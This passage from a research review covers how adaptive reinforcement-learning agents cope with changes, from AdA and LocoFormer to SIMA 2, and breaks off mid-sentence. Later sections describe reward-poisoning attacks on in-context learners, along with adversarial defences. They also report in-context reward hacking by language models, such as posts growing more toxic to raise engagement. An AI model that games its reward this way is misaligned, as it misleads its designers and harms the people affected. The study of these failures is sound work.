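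An agent can also learn to adapt without maximising reward itself. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) trains a separate reinforcement learning agent on each of many tasks and records its whole learning history, from early failures to later successes. A transformer then learns to predict each action from the history before it. Because the recorded agents keep improving, the transformer has to predict actions slightly better than those in the history so far. On a new task, it improves as its own history grows, and it needs less experience than the algorithm that produced the recordings. Gato was trained mostly on recordings of agents that were already skilled, so its data contained little improvement to imitate.

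Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) took a more direct approach in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model, the decision-pretrained transformer, to predict the best action in a given state from a set of recorded interactions with the task. This requires knowing the best actions in the training tasks. The transformer learned to explore when it collected its own data and to act conservatively when it had only a fixed set of recordings, although they had not explicitly trained it to do either.

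Training a model to copy the best action has a drawback when getting information means giving up reward. In Wang and colleagues' 11-armed problem, an expert who already knows which arm gives a reward of 5 doesn't need the information from the eleventh arm, so it never pulls it. A model trained only on that expert's choices won't learn to pull it either, but an agent trained on its total reward over all five pulls can.

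Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, investigated what algorithm a decision-pretrained transformer learns. They trained a small, three-layer model on grids and branching mazes with a hidden reward. In each test maze, the model had to find the reward using a record of another agent's exploration, with unfamiliar codes for the locations. In the grids, it performed almost as well as possible after the reward had appeared in the record just once. Q-learning, a standard method that gradually estimates the value of each action, did worse with the same data. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the transformer took a shortcut in more than 60 percent of tests.

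Fang and Rajan found that the model worked out intermediate results while reading the record, stored them in memory alongside the experiences, and retrieved them when it had to choose an action. This method fitted neither of the two standard descriptions of reinforcement learning, because the model didn't gradually update the value of each action, as model-free methods do, or plan by simulating possible routes, as model-based methods usually do.

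The transformer also seemed to have learned that moves are reversible. When the recorded path reached a location only after passing the reward, the model could still find its way back from there, while Q-learning struggled. This assumption speeds up learning in these mazes, but it would presumably mislead the model in a maze with one-way doors. Fang and Rajan analysed the best of five small models trained on recordings, so agents that learn from reward in more complex environments may work differently.

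### AdA and the hidden rules of XLand 2.0

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, applied the approach of Duan and Wang on a far larger scale. They trained their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in XLand 2.0. The main addition to the original XLand was production rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a rule might replace both with a purple cube. A task can require several such steps in a particular order, which was not possible in the first XLand.

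The game can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment. In one test, "Wrong Pair Disappears", the agent must hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, while another destroys the objects needed to make it. The agent can make a mistake that ruins one trial, remember it, and avoid it in the next. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent got one to six trials at each task during training.

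AdA's memory is a transformer, which can look back at specific past moments. The agent receives the camera image, the goal, the visible rules, its last action and reward, and the time and number of trials left. A plain recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt in this world. Giving that network a way to look up stored memories recovered most of the transformer's advantage.

As with the first XLand agents, most random tasks were too easy or too hard to learn from. The training system therefore kept an archive of 1,000 tasks on which AdA still had a lot to learn. It judged this by the average size of the agent's forecasting error during the last trial,

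|rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ|

where Vₜ is the agent's estimate of future reward at step t. A large error in an early trial may only mean that the agent is exploring, but a large error in the last one suggests that it still hasn't mastered the task. Agents trained on this selection did much better than agents trained on random tasks.

AdA learned by reinforcement learning, but for the first four billion steps it also partly imitated a teacher, a smaller network already trained by reinforcement learning. The first XLand agents also began by partly imitating a teacher. This phase, called distillation, was essential for large networks. In one comparison, a network with 533 million parameters did worse than one with 76 million when both trained without a teacher, but clearly better when both had one. Even a student the same size as its teacher outperformed an agent that trained alone for as long as the teacher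 and student combined.

### Practice on new tasks

The main version of AdA had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. Bauer and colleagues tested it on 1,000 tasks that came from the same generator but had not appeared in training. They divided its reward in the last trial by the best result from a copy of AdA fine-tuned on those tasks, so a score of 1 means AdA matched that copy, which may not have played perfectly.

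On more than 80 percent of the tasks, AdA's last-trial score rose with the number of trials it was given. The largest gain came from adding a second trial, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than it ever had in training. In the task "Wrong Pair Disappears", it tried combinations of objects in the early trials, then collected the right ones more and more directly. Its first attempts were as good as those of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt didn't make them worse.

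AdA did not seem to adjust its exploration to the number of trials it had left. Its first-trial score was the same whether it expected one trial or eight, although over eight trials an agent can earn more total reward by giving up some early reward to gather information. Bauer and colleagues note that AdA's behavior may be the best policy in XLand 2.0, or that their training may have discouraged giving up early reward by giving later rewards less weight.

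They also compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-designed tasks. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and rules. On the test tasks, both AdA and the players improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the players' did. This comparison is the basis for the paper's claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale.

The comparison is evidence of how quickly scores rise, but not of who plays better. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. To try to correct for this, Bauer and colleagues also divided each group's scores by that group's own maximum, but this removes any real difference in skill too. People could also carry lessons from one test task to the next, while AdA's memory started empty each time. And although the 30 test tasks were new to AdA, the researchers had used its performance on them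 to choose its training settings.

"Human timescale" also does not cover AdA's training, which lasted 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second. The human players had practised on only about two dozen tasks, though they also had a lifetime's experience of moving objects around.

AdA could also learn from a demonstration. When a fine-tuned copy of AdA controlled its body in the first trial, AdA did better in later trials than it did without the demonstration, though not as well as the copy. Gato had gained little from demonstrations in new environments, but AdA had trained specifically to use what happened earlier in the same task.

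### Larger networks, longer memories and more tasks

Larger networks made AdA better at adapting. Bauer and colleagues trained seven versions with between 41 million and 533 million parameters for the same number of steps, and the larger ones scored higher, especially when they had more trials. Size helped most on the tasks that agents found hardest, as measured by the 20th percentile, the score that an agent equals or beats on 80 percent of tasks. With the same total computing power, however, the best version had only 141 million parameters, because larger ones completed fewer training steps. The researchers suspect that inefficient code exaggerated how much computing the larger networks needed. When they counted only the computing used to update the weights, larger networks did better.

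A longer memory also helped most on the hardest tasks. Scores rose as the memory grew from 600 steps to 4,200, even though five trials take at most 1,500 steps. This may be because a nominal memory of 1,800 steps directly stores only the most recent 300 and keeps older information only indirectly. The number of training trials also mattered. Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials, while agents trained on up to 24, with a longer memory, kept improving for more than half an hour.

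How much a larger network helped depended on the variety of the tasks. Bauer and colleagues trained networks with 76 million and 175 million parameters on pools of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. Both sizes did better with the larger pool, but the larger network gained more. They conclude that large networks are especially likely to overfit a small pool. This agrees with the regression experiment, in which a larger transformer needed more tasks before it stopped relying on the ones it was trained on.

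The agents can't have memorised the smaller pool of 200 million tasks one by one. They trained for 25 billion steps and spent at least 2,250 on each task they practised, so they covered at most about 11 million tasks. But the smaller pool combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, while the larger one had 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, so the same worlds and games came up about ten times as often in the smaller pool. The variety of worlds and games probably mattered more than the number of tasks.

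AdA's failure on one hand-designed task, "Spacer Tool", shows that even 25 billion tasks can leave out something people find obvious. The player has to bring two objects close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player must push them together with a third object. Human players solved the task, but AdA could not. Bauer and colleagues point out that XLand almost never requires a player to use one object to move another.

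The Bayesian account would lead us to expect this failure. More trials help only if the agent tries the right kind of action in one of them, and AdA had almost never been rewarded for using an object as a tool. The failure shows that an agent can be very good at learning from its mistakes and still try the wrong kinds of action. It is not an example of perturbation fragility, because "Spacer Tool" is a new problem.

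## Does in-context adaptation remove brittleness or move it?

In-context adaptation removes much of an agent's fragility to perturbations when training included changes of the same kind, even if the particular change is new. For other kinds of change, the weakness moves from the task to the agent's prior, its assumptions about which tasks are possible. If training gave the agent no reason to expect a change, it may adapt slowly or not at all. Memory also creates weaknesses that a fixed policy doesn't have. Corrupted rewards can mislead an adaptive agent long after training, and an agent that adapts to reward can discover a loophole while it is in use.

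### Robots that adjust within seconds

Robots constantly meet small physical changes, such as a worn motor, a slippery floor or friction slightly different from that in the simulator. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI prepared for such changes by training a controller entirely in simulation and varying the physics from one simulated world to the next. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, made these worlds steadily harder as training went on. Controllers with a memory showed clear signs of learning to adapt during a test, and the real hand kept working when it wore a glove or had some fingers tied together. However, this doesn't show how much the glove or the ties reduced its performance.

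The evidence from walking robots is more precise. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), working at Skild AI, trained one controller for many robot bodies. Most walking controllers use only the last few hundred milliseconds of data, which is enough for a controller tuned to one robot but not for one that has to identify its body. LocoFormer was trained with PPO on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels, and with widely varying masses, joints and motor settings. Like the agents of Duan and Wang, it kept its memory from one trial to the next, so after falling in one trial it could try something else in the next.

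The memory is a transformer that processes experience in segments and keeps the results from the previous segment. Each layer can use information from one segment further back. With six layers and 128-step segments, the memory can cover up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds.

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on simulated versions of ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on, with 1,000 variations of each on rough ground. A score of 1 means the robot covered the whole distance to its goal. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, was the hardest of the ten.

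| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, first attempt | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer given the body's measurements, with a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Controller trained on that robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The short-memory transformer received the exact shape of each body but only about the last second of experience. It did almost as well as LocoFormer on some robots but failed on TRON1, so an accurate description of the body did not replace experience of moving it. The recurrent network failed here, as a recurrent network had in AdA's world.

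The ten robots were new, but the generator followed the common design principles of legged robots, so they probably resembled many of the training bodies. In a test further from training, Liu and colleagues doubled the range of the random variations, and robots stayed upright longer the more time they had to adapt. They also locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, which never happened in training, and the robot walked on its other three legs. The controller also switched a robot from rolling to walking when they locked its wheels.

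These changes suit adaptation because they show up quickly in the robot's own movements, and because walking on three legs uses skills the controller already has. Adaptation is much harder when the agent has been trained in a way that leads it to attribute evidence of a change to other causes.

### An agent that is certain the arms won't swap

Suppose an agent trains on slot-machine problems with two arms. One arm pays out 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, and this never changes within an episode. An ideally trained agent keeps track of the odds that, say, the left arm is the good one. Each payout from the left arm multiplies the odds by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. On a logarithmic scale, that is a step of 2.20 up or down. While the left arm really is the good one, the average shift per pull is

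0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76

After 50 pulls, the log odds are about 88, so the agent is effectively certain that the left arm is better. If the arms then swap, each further pull of the left arm shifts the log odds back by 1.76 on average, and the agent needs about 50 more pulls before it favours the right arm. During those pulls it wins 10 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, so it misses about 40 payouts. Recovery takes longer the later the swap comes, and after 500 pulls the agent would have needed about 500 more.

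A much cruder rule, changing arms after two failures in a row, would do far better after the swap. An agent using it would leave the left arm after 2.3 pulls on average and lose about two payouts. But when the arms never swap, this rule makes the agent abandon the good arm about once every 110 pulls for no benefit, so training would discourage it. The agent that adapts perfectly to every training task shows perturbation fragility, because it loses most of its reward for 50 pulls on a swapped problem that is as easy as the original.

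Training the agent on tasks where the arms sometimes swap fixes this problem. If the arms have a 1 percent chance of swapping before each pull, the ideal agent is never more than 99 percent sure which arm is currently good. Two failures in a row therefore always make it switch, so it behaves much like the crude rule.

The agent can still fail when it meets a change that training left out. Suppose there is a third arm, which never paid out in training. At test, the third arm starts paying 90 percent of the time and the other two pay 10 percent. The ideal agent gives no weight to this possibility, so it treats the failures as more swaps and keeps switching between the first two arms. For as long as the test lasts, it averages 0.8 fewer payouts per pull than it would get from the third arm. A designer who anticipated this case could add it to training too.

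Real networks only approximate this ideal. A network whose memory fades might recover from the first swap sooner because it has forgotten some of the evidence. But memory alone doesn't make an agent adaptable, because training on a single unchanging game such as *Pong* gives it nothing to adapt to.

### Between the training tasks and beyond them

The example suggests that agents should cope better with new values between those seen in training than with values beyond them. Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, tested both cases with simulated robots. Their agent learned by reinforcement learning from recordings of 20 tasks per environment. It condenses its recent experience into ten numbers, which its policy uses as an estimate of the current task. The agent is also trained to use those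 numbers to help predict the next several steps, so they have to capture how the task works.

In one environment, a two-legged walker trained at target speeds of up to 1 and between 3 and 5, in either direction, and was then tested at speeds between 1 and 3. In another, it trained with moderate speeds and torso lengths and was then tested with speeds and lengths outside both ranges. The table gives average returns on the agent's first attempt at each task.

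| Robot and what varied | New values | Return within training range | Return on new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: speed | Between training values | 786 | 773 |
| Cheetah: speed | Between training values | 706 | 756 |
| Finger: speed | Between training values | 943 | 948 |
| Walker: speed and torso length | Beyond training values | 937 | 788 |
| Cheetah: speed and torso length | Beyond training values | 935 | 866 |
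| Finger: speed and link length | Beyond training values | 972 | 887 |
| Walker: friction | Beyond training values | 578 | 474 |
| Hopper: body mass | Beyond training values | 566 | 583 |

Returns held up on the in-between values but fell by 7 to 18 percent in four of the five tests beyond the training range. They did not fall in the fifth, which used a one-legged hopper. Some of the drops may be partly because a robot with an extreme body or target speed could be harder to control, even for an agent that had trained on it.

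The losses were much larger when the whole task was new. In a Meta-World test with ten training environments, such as opening or pressing different objects with a robot arm, the agent succeeded 83.5 percent of the time in those environments and 15 percent of the time in five new ones. With 45 training environments, the figures were 58.7 and 24 percent. More variety seems to have helped on new tasks, though the two tests held out different environments. Nakhaei and colleagues also estimated that, in most experiments, the largest part of the agent's prediction error came from inferring which task it was in, with smaller parts from its description of the current state and its model of how the world changes.

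A theoretical result explains why more tasks may not be enough. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the gap between an agent's average return on n training tasks and its expected return on test tasks:

gap ≤ [√(2D) + √(2I/n) + √(2A)] / (1 − γ)

D measures how much the distributions of training and test tasks differ in starting states, rules and rewards. I is the information that the agent's shared weights hold about the particular training tasks, and A is the average information that each adapted policy holds about its own task. More training tasks can shrink the middle term, but they leave D unchanged if they come from the same source. Liu also considers agents that train on a broad set of tasks but are used on only a few kinds, and finds that adding weakly related tasks has limited benefit. These are upper bounds,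 so a large D removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the agent will fail; the hopper, for example, did well anyway.

### Imaginary tasks and hard tasks

One way to reduce the mismatch is to invent training tasks beyond the real ones. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, represent each training task as a point z in a learned space and create virtual tasks by mixing the points:

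z_new = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + …, where the weights α add up to 1

If some weights are negative, the new point can lie outside the training tasks. For example, suppose one task requires the agent to push an object 10 centimetres, another requires 20, and the space represents distance faithfully. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 then give a task of 25 centimetres. A learned model supplies the rewards and movements for this imaginary task, and the agent trains on it along with the real ones.

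In a pushing task, RL², the recurrent method of Duan and colleagues, succeeded 98 percent of the time when the test goals came from the training area, 79 percent when they came from a gap inside that area, and 38 percent when they came from outside it. Kim and colleagues' method, which uses virtual tasks, succeeded 98, 98 and 92 percent of the time. The two agents differ in other ways too, but when Kim and colleagues removed the virtual tasks from their method in two other environments, its performance dropped significantly.

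This is a large improvement for more distant goals. But the mixture can only extend differences already present among the training tasks. For example, combining pushes of different lengths can produce a longer push but not a sticky table. The virtual tasks are also only as accurate as the model that generates them. Kim and colleagues had to limit how much the agent relied on the model's predicted movements, because errors in those predictions made the agent overestimate its future rewards.

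Another weakness is that training for the average can leave an agent poor at rare, difficult tasks. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, train for the average return on the worst share α of tasks instead:

CVaR_α = E[V | V ≤ q_α]

V is the agent's expected return on a randomly chosen task, and q_α is the level that a share α of the tasks fall below. When α is 1, the objective is the average return over all tasks, and as α approaches 0, it becomes the return on the worst task. The RoML algorithm identifies the tasks the agent does badly on and trains on them more often.

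They illustrate the difference with an agent that has to cross an abyss. The short route is a bridge that gets slippery in the rain, and the amount of rain varies between tasks. An agent trained for average performance takes the bridge and occasionally falls off, while agents trained for the worst cases take a longer, safer route.

RoML raised the return on the worst 5 percent of tasks in all 18 experiments with simulated robots. For a running robot of varying mass, that return rose 17 percent, from 1,072 to 1,259. Some of the other gains were negligible, such as from 1,365 to 1,368 for a four-legged robot. Average returns improved in only five of the 18 experiments.

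RoML assumes that designers know the distribution of tasks and can choose which tasks to train on. Like the adversary that chose mazes for the mouse, it can select only from tasks the generator can produce. In the slot-machine example, it could make rare swaps more common in training, but it could not add a paying third arm if the generator never produced one.

### From Vintix to Vintix II

Training one agent across many domains might give it a broader prior. Vintix (2025) tried this with algorithm distillation, which imitates learning histories. It adapted well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched to the decision-pretrained transformer, which learns to predict a skilled demonstrator's actions. They trained it on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot control, driving and heating systems, and held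 out 46 tasks. Like Gato, it learned by imitation, so this is evidence about adaptation more than about reinforcement learning.

With 2,500 demonstration steps on each new task, the model scored over 75 percent of the way from random play to the demonstrator's level in four of the ten domains: driving, two kinds of building control, and a set of control problems from engineering and physics. It beat the original Vintix by 63 percent on new Meta-World tasks, 17 percent on tasks with two robot hands, and 4 percent on simulated walking robots with altered bodies. Its training data was also about three times as large, so the new method may not account for the whole gain.

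The model also did about as well without demonstrations as with them in eight of the ten domains. This may mean that it adapts quickly or that the new tasks there needed little adaptation. On its training tasks, the model was near the demonstrator's level from the first episode in four domains. It did clearly worse without demonstrations on new Meta-World tasks and new tasks with two robot hands, which differ more from the training tasks. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models use information well but are still limited in exploring to get it.

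It also cannot adapt to a completely new domain, because each group of tasks with the same inputs and actions has its own trained encoder and decoder. These built-in parts limit in advance what the agent can adapt to, as XLand's fixed controls do.

### When the rewards in memory are wrong

Unlike a conventional trained policy, an agent like RL² or AdA still uses rewards after training, so anything that corrupts those rewards can change its behaviour even though its weights stay fixed.

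Suppose two arms give rewards that average 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker alters one reward in five, subtracting 1 if it came from the first arm and adding 1 if it came from the second. The agent now sees average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that simply compares averages will choose the worse arm, and more experience will make it more confident in that choice. A faulty sensor could have the same effect.

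Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks that alter the rewards the decision-pretrained transformer sees. Their attacker sees the true reward and replaces it on a random fraction of steps. It is trained by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's true return, with a penalty for changing the rewards too much. The agent sees only the resulting rewards and isn't told whether there is an attacker.

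The defence is to train the agent and a population of attackers together. In each round, the agent collects corrupted experience and learns to predict the action that is actually best, which the training program supplies. The attackers then adjust to the improved agent. On slot-machine problems with a learned attacker, the resulting agent significantly outperformed standard algorithms, including some designed to withstand corrupted rewards. The defence also carried over to attackers that respond to the agent's past behaviour, and to problems in which actions affect later states.

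This fix works like training on swaps, because it makes corrupted rewards one of the possibilities the agent considers. It works better than a list of known attacks would, since the attackers keep looking for new ones. But Sasnauskas and colleagues still have to decide how often an attacker may interfere and what it may change. An attacker that altered the agent's observations, for instance, would fall outside their setup.

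How easily false data can mislead an agent depends on what the agent keeps in memory. LocoFormer's policy uses past states and actions but not rewards, so false rewards during use can't mislead it, though false sensor readings could.

### Finding a loophole after deployment

Correct rewards can also cause problems if they don't match what the designer wants. In the boat race, the agent took a long period of training to learn to circle in the lagoon, and its developers could have noticed and stopped it before anyone used it. An agent that adapts to reward can learn the same behavior in memory. It might hit the reappearing targets by accident in one trial, get a high score and hit them deliberately in the next. Tests of the trained agent would miss this if they ended before it discovered the strategy.

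Memory can make an agent use an exploit much more often. Suppose a trained agent finds an exploit by chance in 1 percent of its trials, and the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour. Without memory, the agent uses the exploit in about one of every 100 trials. If it remembers all 100 trials and repeats whatever has earned the most reward, it uses the exploit in about 37 of them. Wiping the memory every five trials reduces that to about three, but also erases anything useful the agent has learned.

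The first examples come from language models. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) found that models trained to be honest can start to hack rewards through in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, reflects on the result and tries again. Earlier that year, Pan and colleagues described a related problem in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In their example, an agent tries to increase engagement on social media, and its posts become more toxic as it learns from the response to earlier ones. The observed reward is engagement, but the designer's hidden reward presumably includes not making people angry.

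Both papers concern language models, which already know a lot about how scoring systems work. An agent like AdA lacks that knowledge and would have to find an exploit by trial and error. But it has trained to explore, notice what earns reward and repeat it, which are the abilities needed to find an exploit. The first XLand agents could not see their reward, so they had no direct way to learn from it during a task.

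The case is less clear for a model trained by imitation, such as Vintix II. It receives rewards as input, but it was trained to predict what a demonstrator would do, and it uses the rewards mainly to identify the task. It might therefore not use an exploit that no demonstrator used.

### The verdict on each failure

Adaptation does make agents less fragile to perturbations, and LocoFormer's adaptation to a locked knee is better evidence of this than any score on tasks from the training generator. The remaining fragility depends on the agent's prior, which is harder to inspect than a game score. An agent can adapt quickly in every test its designers run and still be as slow to change course as the one with the swapped arms. A useful test would make easy changes like those in *HackAtari* partway through an episode, after the agent has had time to become confident, and count how many steps it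 takes to recover.

There is no sign that adaptation reduces loophole exploitation, and there is good reason to expect adaptation to increase it when an agent sees its reward during use. An agent that adapts better gets more of the observed reward sooner. Whether this also increases the hidden reward depends on how well the two rewards agree in a situation that the designers may never have seen.

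## Does a pretrained language and vision model make game-playing agents sturdier?

Building an agent on a pretrained model probably makes it sturdier, most clearly when someone rewords an instruction or the world looks different. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, built on the company's Gemini model, completes tasks in unfamiliar games that its predecessor could not. But the two agents also differ in their data and training method, and a test in an unfamiliar game does not measure how fragile an agent is to perturbations. The best language models now work out the rules of new puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person needs. Results are more mixed when researchers disguise or alter games the models already know.

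### From SIMA 1 to SIMA 2

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced DeepMind's SIMA 1, a single agent that followed short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", in many 3D games. It learned by imitating people. It started with pretrained image encoders but learned language from scratch, so its vocabulary was limited to the words people had used to annotate its training games.

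*SIMA 2* (2025) describes SIMA 1's successor, which is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Gemini. It is a vision-language-action model, a pretrained vision and language model that developers train further to output actions. Like SIMA 1, it sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It writes actions as text in a fixed format, which a program converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. It can also write replies to the user or reasoning for its own use. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it first wrote that this meant the red house down the street.

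Most of the training data came from people playing seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*, and three research environments. Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving live instructions and the other carrying them out. Recordings of play don't contain the player's thoughts, so the SIMA Team had the larger Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue to a fairly small number of good examples. SIMA 2 learned to imitate all of this, along with some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data to limit how much it forgot.

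SIMA 2 then trained by reinforcement learning in the same ten environments. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program to check the result. The agent earned reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about what it saw, and some tasks gave extra reward for following instructions closely. Unlike Gato, it learned partly from reward, although its basic skills came from earlier imitation.

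In the training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as people who had played the games before. It remained weak at combat, which needs quick and precise control.

### Two games it had never played

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in two games kept out of training. One was *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that first went on sale in June 2024. The other was *Minecraft*, where the team used 50 types of task from MineDojo, a public test suite, with 15 starting configurations for each. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. In *Minecraft*, SIMA 1 managed only two types of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 managed 26.

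The count of 26 may make SIMA 2 look more reliable than it is. If one success in 15 attempts is enough for a task type to count, an agent with a 5 percent chance of success on every attempt would complete about 27 of the 50 types on average. SIMA 2's average success rate was higher than 5 percent, since it beat SIMA 1 by more than ten points, but the count alone doesn't show that it could do any of the 26 consistently.

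The team also recruited people who had played video games but never *ASKA* or *Minecraft*. After reading written instructions on the controls and core mechanics, they succeeded on about 32 percent of their first attempts at 25 *ASKA* tasks and about 19 percent of those at 16 *Minecraft* tasks. The team concludes that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a human newcomer, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People more often ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored poorly.

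The comparison also leaves out how quickly people learn. The team used only people's first attempts because the players were no longer true beginners after two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has a short memory and would presumably gain less from practicing a few tasks.

SIMA 2 also played the opening 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, a story-driven game in which the player clears slime with a suction device. A person told it what to do at each stage, but it worked out how to use the device from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen. It could also find its way to landmarks in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another DeepMind model, although it had trained only in games and research environments. DeepMind reported no success rates for these demonstrations.

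### A sharp contrast with brittle agents?

The SIMA Team writes that this broad generalisation is "in sharp contrast to the brittle initial generation" of agents trained from scratch, and cites an experiment with *Breakout* in which Kansky and colleagues moved the paddle by a few pixels in a game the agents had already learned to play. *ASKA* and *Minecraft* are whole new games, so success there doesn't show what would happen if someone recoloured the berries in *Valheim* or made the character jump slightly higher. The team's tests in familiar games began from saved states that weren't in the training data, but the maps, menus and items were mostly the same.

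The claim has more support when it comes to following instructions. SIMA 2 can follow commands in French, German and Mandarin, even though all its game training was in English. It also chops down a tree when given emojis of an axe and a tree. Game recordings annotated in English could not have taught it French, so this ability must come from Gemini's pretraining. The evidence would be stronger with success rates for the same tasks in English and French.

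It is harder to say how much pretraining helped in the unseen games. SIMA 2 also had a different network, a new training game, synthetic reasoning data and a stage of reinforcement learning, and any of these could have contributed. And SIMA 1 was not trained entirely from scratch. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, its image encoders had trained on pictures from some of the games its developers held out from imitation, so those games were not entirely new to it.

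Pretraining alone was not enough to play the games well. The SIMA Team tested ordinary Gemini models on the automatically checked tasks in the ten training environments, after considerable work on the prompts. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2 percent of the time and Pro 7.0 percent. These low scores don't show that pretraining contributed little, because an agent can't use its knowledge of what a campfire looks like if it can't steer towards one. To measure the contribution, researchers could give a network of the same design the same game training from random starting weights, then compare it with the pretrained version in *ASKA*.

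*Minecraft* raises a further problem because the web is full of guides to it. Gemini may have learned how to craft a pickaxe in pretraining, before SIMA 2 was trained to play games. The team chose *ASKA* partly because it was recent enough to make this less likely, and SIMA 2's lead there suggests that it wasn't just recalling *Minecraft* guides. But *ASKA* shares a lot with the training games, including gathering, crafting and building, and one of those games, *Valheim*, is also about Viking survival.

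Game training also cost SIMA 2 some of Gemini's other abilities. The figures below are relative changes from the original model's scores.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

A model that had scored 50 in mathematics would now score about 42. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression. It is small compared with what some robotics researchers have seen after training on actions alone, when models completely lost the ability to converse, but losing a fifth of the science score is still a large drop. If an agent copes with new wording and new objects because of what it learned in pretraining, further training that erodes this knowledge could also make it less sturdy.

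### Gemini sets the tasks and marks them

SIMA 2 can continue training in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable in the current situation. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The score reflects whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted actions. SIMA 2 then trains on these scored attempts, and the task-setting model can direct it towards skills that need work. The SIMA Team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of recordings.

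The first test of this used a fixed set of *ASKA* tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. The agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them at the start and on all of them by the end, when its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

The same Gemini judge produced both the training reward and these results, so the results show only that the observed reward went up. An agent trained against a learned judge may find behaviour that the judge overrates. The team already had programs that could check *ASKA* tasks by reading text on the screen. Plotting the programs' results beside the judge's scores would have shown whether the two rose together.

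A longer test gives better confirmation. After practising tasks that Gemini had invented, the agent followed a person's instructions through *ASKA*'s technology tree, the sequence in which players unlock new tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game determines whether the shelter is built, so the result can't be due to a lenient judge. It is evidence that the agent learned real skills, though a person still decided what it should do next.

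The team also let SIMA 2 practise in urban scenes generated by Genie 3 and then tested it in natural ones. Scores rose on nearly all urban tasks and most natural ones. These gains suggest transfer between very different settings, but the evidence is weaker because the scores again came from Gemini. As with RoboCat's fine-tuning, the gains also don't show that the original agent was robust.

### Other pretrained players

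ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) takes a similar approach to SIMA 2. Its agent also uses a keyboard and mouse, and it was trained on over 500 billion tokens of gameplay and other data. It succeeded about twice as often as the previous best agent on open-world *Minecraft* tasks. In 3D web games it had not seen, it came close to the performance of people playing for the first time. ByteDance's Lumine is a similar agent for open 3D worlds, and the SIMA Team lists it among agents that learn from existing demonstrations.

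NitroGen modestly outperformed an identical network trained from scratch. This comparison is cleaner, but it measures the benefit of pretraining on footage of other games, not on web text and images.

General-purpose models with no special training for a game can play it poorly in real time. *AtariBench* (2026) tested vision-language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for 30 seconds at a time on 20 Atari games. PPO agents trained on single games came first in 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. Agents of this kind collapsed on *HackAtari*'s altered games, so a high score on the ordinary game is weak evidence of sturdiness. Running the vision-language models on the same altered games would show whether their lower scores hold up better.

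### New puzzles in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether a player can make sense of an unfamiliar game. Its turn-based puzzle games come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan a solution. People with no preparation have solved all of the games.

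The score depends on efficiency as well as success. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, each completed level earns

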